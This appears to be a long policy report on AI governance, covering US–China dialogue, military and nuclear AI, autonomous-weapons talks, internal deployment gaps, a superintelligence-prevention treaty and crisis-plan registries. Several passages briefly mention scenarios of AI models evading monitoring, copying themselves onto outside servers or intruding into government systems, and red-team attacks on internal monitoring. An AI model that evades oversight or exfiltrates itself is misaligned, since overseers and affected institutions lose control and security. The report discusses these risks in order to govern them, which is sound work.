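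The more recent American experience with China is less encouraging. In the summer of 2022, China suspended several military contacts in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If China treated the AI channel the same way, the channel might go unused when tensions were highest and a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

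### How far should the talks go?

Most specialists favour starting small. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander support a modest technical exchange. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Laboratories could, for instance, describe a new kind of jailbreak without sharing the model they found it in. Such exchanges require little trust but exclude the most dangerous information.

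Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, has proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own developers for its own reasons, and the two would share some of what they learned. Neither would have to inspect the other, because neither would be relying on the other's promise. The idea works well for risks that a government wants to prevent whatever its rival does, such as criminals using its companies' models to attack its hospitals. It works less well when caution could put a country at a disadvantage. If American officials believed that a six-month delay would let Chinese companies catch up, parallel efforts would not assure them that China was delaying too.

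The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to define urgent safety concerns, share research and consider slowing frontier development. A full arms-control agreement would go further by limiting training and having inspectors check compliance. Inspectors could start by counting chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. A reliable count would let them calculate an upper limit on the size of the model a site could train in a given time.

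Such a limit would be difficult to enforce for long. It would need tightening as algorithms improved, and a state might hide a data centre or split a training run across several. Inspectors would need access to sites that both countries guard closely. China has no obvious reason to reveal its chip stocks to the government restricting its supply, and the United States would give up part of its lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

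Distrust also affects the smaller proposals. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The question is fair, since American testing before release is voluntary.

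These doubts are a good reason not to begin with a treaty, but a weaker argument against an alert channel, which is most useful between governments that distrust each other. Neither government has to accept the other's explanation, and each can check it against its own evidence. Promptly reporting a few minor incidents would let each side learn how reliable the other's warnings are before it had to depend on one in a crisis.

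## Military and nuclear uses of AI

The US–China dialogue and most international texts on AI address military AI only marginally. Armed forces must follow the general laws of war whatever technology they use, but no treaty in force deals specifically with military AI. Governments have made several political commitments on the subject, though the United States has declined to join some of the newer ones.

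### Why civilian texts leave out defence

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. The EU's AI Act likewise does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel and Global Dialogue to non-military AI. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the resolution also excludes military uses.

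Governments have practical reasons for leaving military uses out of AI agreements. A defence ministry will not describe its targeting software to foreign officials, and the digital ministries that usually negotiate these agreements have no authority over armed forces. Fewer countries would probably have joined an agreement that covered weapons.

The same AI model can have both civilian and military uses. A model that summarises documents for an insurance company can also summarise intelligence reports for officers choosing targets. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used a program called the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April 2026.

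### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law governs how states and armed groups fight, including when they use AI, even without rules specific to AI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that this law covers all kinds of weapons, including future ones. The United States, Russia and China accepted in 2019 that the law applies fully to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

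A commander may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The commander must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people and states, not on machines. If a drone's software mistakes a school bus for an army truck, the state that used the drone may be responsible for the attack. A commander who knew that software often made such mistakes could face prosecution for war crimes.

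Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. For an AI-guided drone, the reviewers would need to know how often the software confuses civilian vehicles with military ones, whether it does so more often in bad weather, and whether an operator can stop an attack.

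A weapons review is the closest thing in international law to a compulsory safety test for AI. But each state conducts its own, and does not have to publish the result or prove that a review took place. A software update could also change how a weapon behaves after its review, and states have not agreed when an update requires a new one. A program that only recommends targets to an officer might not be reviewed at all, because a government could argue that it is not a weapon.

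### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

The declaration's ten measures are mostly precautions that a careful military would take anyway. States should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train staff to understand a system's limits, and test each system throughout its working life. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The declaration is a political commitment and does not provide for inspectors or require states to report. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from it, but has shown little interest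 in building on it.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the two leading AI powers has fallen with each one:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
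| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The signatories at A Coruña, in Spain, included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. They agreed to 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The principles are not binding, so the United States and China gained no legal freedom by refusing to sign, but they avoided making a public promise that critics could later cite against them.

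### The General Assembly votes

Large majorities in the United Nations General Assembly have supported non-binding resolutions on military AI. The vote counts in the table come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, its *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and an earlier UN press release.

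| Subject and vote | For | Against | Abstained | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
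| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The vote totals barely changed, but the United States, which had supported the military AI resolution in 2024, voted against the later one. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation explained its vote by warning of a global regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution was much milder, encouraging states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranging a three-day meeting to discuss them.

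That meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Many participants warned that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for human judgement, which could cause unnecessary civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed any binding measure, Klare reports, and participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful.

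### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want a sixth on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

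A group of governmental experts did the detailed work. Its chair kept a "rolling text", a draft that changed after each round of talks. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set conditions on the rest. For example, an army might have to limit a weapon's targets, or where and for how long it could operate, so that people kept enough control over its attacks.

In June, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked states to strengthen the rolling text and start negotiating a protocol at the CCW's review conference in November. It later described the draft elements as "a strong and sufficient basis" for a binding treaty. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called the conference the "clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But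 Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the experts adopted a heavily weakened report in September.

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority then gave up one part of its proposal after another. Løvold describes how the experts' proposed task changed:

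| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

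Delegates accepted the last version. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this significant progress after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*).

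The diplomat's view seems fair. The experts now have a deadline to produce a text, but Russia or the United States can still block that text or its adoption as a protocol. They could also agree to a document that only restates existing law.

### Is existing law enough?

States mainly disagree about whether humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons adequately. Russia argues that it does, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Israel also opposed a commitment to binding rules. China abstained on the Assembly's 2023 and 2025 resolutions. It has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

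Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the case for a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the majority's view that states did not design the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. More countries are willing to vote for a resolution, which commits them to less. The group put support for a UN General Assembly resolution at 163 states (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

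Suppose a commander releases twenty drones to search 500 square kilometres for six hours and destroy any tanks they find. No civilians are in the area when the drones take off, but four hours later refugees are walking along the same road as a tank column. The law forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, but the commander had to judge this before the refugees arrived. Existing law applies to the attack, as Russia argues, but states disagree about whether that law requires the commander to keep watching, recall the drones or choose a smaller area. A protocol could settle this in advance by limiting the area and duration of such attacks.

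The opponents have a better argument about enforcement. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and an army could switch from one to the other by changing the software, so an inspector could not learn much by counting drones. A treaty would depend heavily on states' own discipline, as weapons reviews do now. It could still give officers a clear rule to follow and prosecutors a clearer one to apply.

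Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and by December 2025 several of its parties reportedly intended to withdraw. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stronger than anything Russia would accept, but most of the largest arms producers probably wouldn't join at first. Countries that fear an invasion might be even less willing to give up autonomous drones than mines, because the drones can keep attacking after an enemy jams their radio links.

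### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They made this political commitment without signing an agreement, and each government described it in its own account of the meeting.

The commitment to human control over nuclear launches covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and puts the chance of error at one in a million. A president with ten minutes to respond believes it and orders a launch. The government could still say that it had kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

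Neither government can check what the other does, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret equipment and their software could change the day after an inspection. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication could help the two governments discuss a false alarm, but it would not let them verify who or what controls the weapons.

Neither government appears to have formally repeated the 2024 wording. The Shenzhen understanding on involving humans in military decisions, as Bessent described it, covers more decisions but is vaguer, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is arguably involved. The US Congress was more specific about nuclear weapons in December 2024, when it passed a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them.

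In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would cover the early-warning example. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, asked other states to do the same, but the final version nine months later did not. Russia is not known to have made a similar pledge.

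Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution in 2025: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan did not. The Assembly demanded human control over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Britain and France could easily object to the reference to elimination, or to the scope of the demand, and still want a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But their votes show how hard it would be to agree on a common text, even for a widely shared principle.

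The five largest nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, all fund a research centre on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament research institute set up in 2026, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said it was difficult to tell when humans lose control as AI spreads through early warning and intelligence gathering. The centre also plans voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI.

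### NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's rules

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and shifted the emphasis from caution to fast adoption. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that it also ordered a broad revision of Biden-era safeguards on military AI. A framework issued under Biden's memorandum had forbidden agencies to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. That ban may no longer have a basis in presidential policy, although the statement by Congress still stands.

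The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It does not ban the weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the approval requirement when there is an urgent military need.

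The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in June 2026 that it expected the Pentagon to update the directive soon, perhaps radically (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). Tan (2026) argues for a narrower update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The approval process is probably the part most worth keeping, because its two rounds require named officials to look at the test results and take responsibility, while "appropriate" judgement can mean almost anything.

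NSPM-11 also affects developers by requiring agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Companies can still write limits on military use into their contracts, but they now have more reason to expect to lose government business if they do.

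In the autumn, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan. The experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to draft their instrument, and the new command could already have autonomous weapons in service by then.

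## Developers and activities that no agreement reaches

Armed forces are the largest deliberate exception in these agreements, but many civilian developers fall outside them too. A developer's duties depend much more on where it is based, where it sells and whether it releases its model than on how dangerous its work is. The table covers six cases as of early December 2026. "None" means that no AI-specific rule or promise normally applies, although ordinary laws against fraud or hacking still do. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples.

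| Case | Binding international duty | Political commitment | Reporting duty | Outside testing | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company using an unreleased model internally | None | Seoul commitments, if it signed them | Risk summaries and some incidents, to California | Voluntary | None |
| Chinese company publishing weights | None | Seoul commitments, for three companies | Network incidents in China | None | US licences for its chips, but not for the weights |
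| Developer in a state that has joined little | None | None | None | None | US licences for chips, depending on the country |
| Company serving the EU | None | Seoul commitments, if it signed them | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Possible, by the AI Office | None |
| Military programme | General laws of war | The 2023 declaration, in 58 states | None | None | Licences for weapons and dual-use items sold abroad |
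| Group fine-tuning downloaded weights | None | None | None | None | None |

The first column is nearly empty because the Council of Europe's convention is not in force. If it were, its research exclusion would still leave an American company largely free to use an unreleased model, and it would not bind China or the state that has joined few agreements. A company serving the European market is subject to the EU's own AI Act. People who fine-tune a downloaded model would have duties only if their government imposed them.

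Two kinds of developers have made no political commitments. Developers in states that have joined few agreements did not sign the Seoul commitments, and their governments may not have endorsed any of the summit texts. Nobody has asked groups that fine-tune other companies' models to make any commitments.

Reporting duties do not cover three cases. The developer in the isolated state has nobody to report to unless it enters a market with reporting rules. A military programme reports only to its own government. Reporting laws for frontier models mainly apply to the original developer, which cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

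Outside testing is missing in four cases. China assesses AI services offered to the public, so a company that only publishes weights may not need an assessment. A state that has joined few agreements probably has no institute able to test a frontier model. Armed forces review their own weapons. Most fine-tuned models go untested because nobody outside the group that made them knows they exist.

US export controls have three gaps. The control list has no entry for model weights, so the controls don't restrict how an American company uses its own model. An American company also needs no US licence to serve customers in Europe, because the United States has no general restriction on foreigners' use of models. Finally, the controls exempt weights that a developer has published.

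The fine-tuning group has the fewest entries in the table, but the model it starts from is usually some months behind the best. The American company's internal model may be the most capable in the world, and the only compulsory outside check on it is a confidential summary sent to a state emergency office.

### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent and all other countries together had 10 percent, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026). American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 percent of all these models. UN News (2026) reports that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

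An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover about 90 percent of this computing power, while one among all other UN members would cover about 10 percent. The figures include only clusters that researchers know about, so they would miss a secret military one, but this is unlikely to change the overall split.

The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their absence has little effect on how companies train frontier models today. It matters more during an incident, because a government outside these discussions is less likely to know whom to contact when a foreign company's AI agents enter its systems. It could also matter if developers began looking for countries with fewer rules.

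### Models that stay inside the company

A company's internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than the ones it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that researchers may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

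Companies already rely heavily on such systems. Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and its staff reported that a preview version made them four times as productive on average, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month.

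Rules that take effect at release come too late to govern how a company uses a model internally before then. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, uses it to write code and design experiments for the next one, and releases the first model in September. The EU's code of practice requires a detailed report when the company puts the model on the market, and the report must describe how the company has used it, including in developing other models. But by September the model has had six months of access to the company's systems, and its successor may be nearly finished. If the company never releases the model, the main document the AI Office receives is the company's general safety framework.

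Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", which suggests that internal use is covered. But it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A model that handles a company's payroll would clearly fall outside that exemption, but a model that designs experiments for its successor might not. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats coverage of internal use as an open question.

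California's SB 53 covers internal use explicitly. Developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every quarter. This is a real advance on a rule triggered by release, but Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in it:

- Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", and the law does not define the word.
- The state receives summaries but not the test data behind them.
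- Nobody independently verifies what the company writes.
- A company can keep changing an internal model between reports, and the law does not specify which changes require a new disclosure.

New York's law has the same gaps. It will require developers to register, so officials will know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. A bill in the US Congress would go further by letting regulators demand code, data and weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company released a system to outsiders.

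Regulators learn about public models from customers, journalists and rival companies. They have no such sources for models that companies use only internally, so they may not know what to ask for. Other dangerous industries avoid this problem by giving officials earlier access. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a medicine on people.

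Charnock and colleagues list what AI developers could disclose. A company would explain what its internal models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of their changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would also describe its monitoring and its attempts to defeat that monitoring. It would publish scores on a few research benchmarks after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

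Developers could reasonably object that these details would help their rivals. A misaligned model might also learn from them how to avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. That would probably protect most secrets, but a regulator would still have to rely on what the company wrote. Letting outsiders test the systems is more reliable. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

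### Would developers move to escape the rules?

Companies often argue that strict rules would push AI development elsewhere. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers move to countries with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the wider argument that safety rules slow development too much, and calls the idea that Chinese AI development is a "wild west" largely a myth. There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers relocate.

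Some organisations avoid places with stricter rules. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, includes "regulatory flight" among the reasons. The term covers decisions not to develop a technology in a particular region, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a laboratory has relocated.

Finance offers a possible but weak parallel. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of new digital tokens after American regulators became stricter in July 2017. The sellers could reach buyers anywhere and had little to move, so relocating to Europe was a realistic option. Moving would be harder for a frontier developer, which would have to relocate thousands of specialists and find a new supply of chips and electricity.

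Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Malaysia is better evidence, because it suggests training can move across a border when there is a strong reason. But the companies stayed in China, and they were looking for chips rather than trying to escape a safety rule.

Safety rules do not seem to have driven out the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco almost a year after California's law took effect, and both signed the EU's code. But these rules are easy to comply with, and companies might respond very differently to a law that could delay their best model by six months.

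Moving abroad would also create new problems, because three-quarters of the largest clusters' computing power is in the United States and American chip rules are less strict for companies headquartered there. Moving would not help a company that wanted to keep its European customers, either. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the AI Act's introductory text extends it to providers outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. The Act's drafters included this to prevent circumvention.

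A law based on market access cannot constrain a company that uses its model only internally. A strict national rule on internal use would therefore give developers a stronger reason to move than a rule on sales would. An agreement between governments would add the most by covering internal use, because a company would gain nothing by moving from one participating country to another.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

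Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have drafted the most far-reaching agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers think the halt might need to last decades, until people know how to build such systems safely. Existing AI services could continue during the halt.

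| Training run | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The treaty would cap training compute at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit.

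Within 120 days, each government would register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and its chips' serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. For a training run that needed approval, the developer would also have to show inspectors its code and data.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could train a small model. Reaching the banned level of 10^24 operations would take about two years.

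Better algorithms would gradually make this calculation out of date. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, or nine days on the same 16 chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues later estimated the annual gain at about sixfold, which would shorten the four years to about two and a half. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

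The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council on which each had a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspectors, cameras, power measurements, and reruns of declared work to check that operators had described it truthfully. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

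Inspections this intrusive have precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain missile plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras to watch nuclear sites. Checking computers is harder because the same chip can run a permitted model or train a banned one.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A government could also help hide its own secret project. Research is even harder to police, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside risky organisations.

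The treaty would stop large modifications of published models but not small-scale fine-tuning. A group with fewer than 16 H100s could still download a model and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards.

The main objection is that neither government would sign, because the United States would lose its lead and China would lose its secrecy. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk, which many experts put at around a 10 percent chance of human extinction. They also say governments could start with transparency measures and add restrictions later. The veto would at least prevent other countries from outvoting the United States. But leaders would have to accept the danger before a catastrophe occurs, and so far they have accepted even much weaker measures only when these were voluntary.

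The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem capable enough to advance AI research very much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a large part of that research, an agreement would have to control how people ran them as well as how they trained them. Companies now use AI research assistants, so governments would probably need these more intrusive controls from the start.

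### A registry of crisis plans

Mengesha argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026) that company safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and contain little about how a company would work with others in an emergency if its safeguards failed. A framework may specify when its developer must stop a release, but it is much less likely to specify what a cloud provider, a hospital network and a government should do if a model copies itself onto outside servers.

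Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for such scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each declare what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For a scenario in which an agent has entered a foreign government's computers, the developer might promise to shut down the agent within an hour and send its logs to the victim within a day, and the cloud provider might promise to isolate the servers. Comparing the plans could reveal that each company expected the other to contact the victim.

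The registry could also make cooperation more likely. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI developers face similar uncertainty about where the danger begins. A registry would show each company what the others had said they would do, though it would not remove that uncertainty.

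An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and set the criteria for auditing the plans. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

A company could still file an impressive plan that it had neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Drills would expose some of these plans, but they would not reveal that a company had privately reached a trigger. The bond would work only if outsiders could find out what was happening inside the company, so the registry needs something like the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose.

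A registry without enforcement cannot guarantee that anyone will follow a plan. Mengesha accepts this but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because organisations need practice. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. One country could start it, or two allies such as the United States and Britain. This is a persuasive case for trying a registry, since people can learn whom to call from even a mediocre plan. But the registry is a weak basis for allowing a more dangerous model, and a government would risk allowing one if it offered lighter regulation in return for good paperwork.

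### Shared tests and severity levels

The World Internet Conference proposed in November 2026 that countries connect their existing rules. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the proposal, as did European researchers, but it does not represent their employers' positions. Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so a Chinese-led forum may involve some developers that the Western-led texts do not cover.

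Companies would record their safety commitments, test results and remaining risks, with dates for review. Incident reports would use common fields, much like those in the OECD's form, and would include the severity of the harm. Countries would share information about near misses, name specialist contacts and agree on deadlines for responding.

Agreed severity levels could save time in a crisis. The nuclear industry has a seven-level scale for this purpose, and a foreign official who hears that an accident is rated level seven immediately knows that it is as serious as Chernobyl. AI incidents are harder to rank. An agent that reads thousands of passwords but uses none of them has caused little harm, but the next agent might cause a great deal. A useful scale would have to rate the harm an incident caused separately from the harm a similar one could cause.

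The proposal describes three levels of checking. Reviewers would first read a company's commitments and records, then test how its systems behave. Governments would also explore technical checks, such as chips that can prove what software they are running. Outside specialists would do much of this work, but the proposal does not create an inspectorate or give anyone a right of entry.

A company could therefore leave an internal model out of its records. The proposal also calls for records of how people use and redistribute open-weight models, which seems unrealistic because a person planning a crime would not keep such records.

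The World Internet Conference proposes starting with pilots and making different national systems compatible, without waiting for governments to agree on a single set of rules. Its survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Common reporting forms would be a sensible start for the rest, but a country will have little to put in them until it has a law that requires its developers to report.
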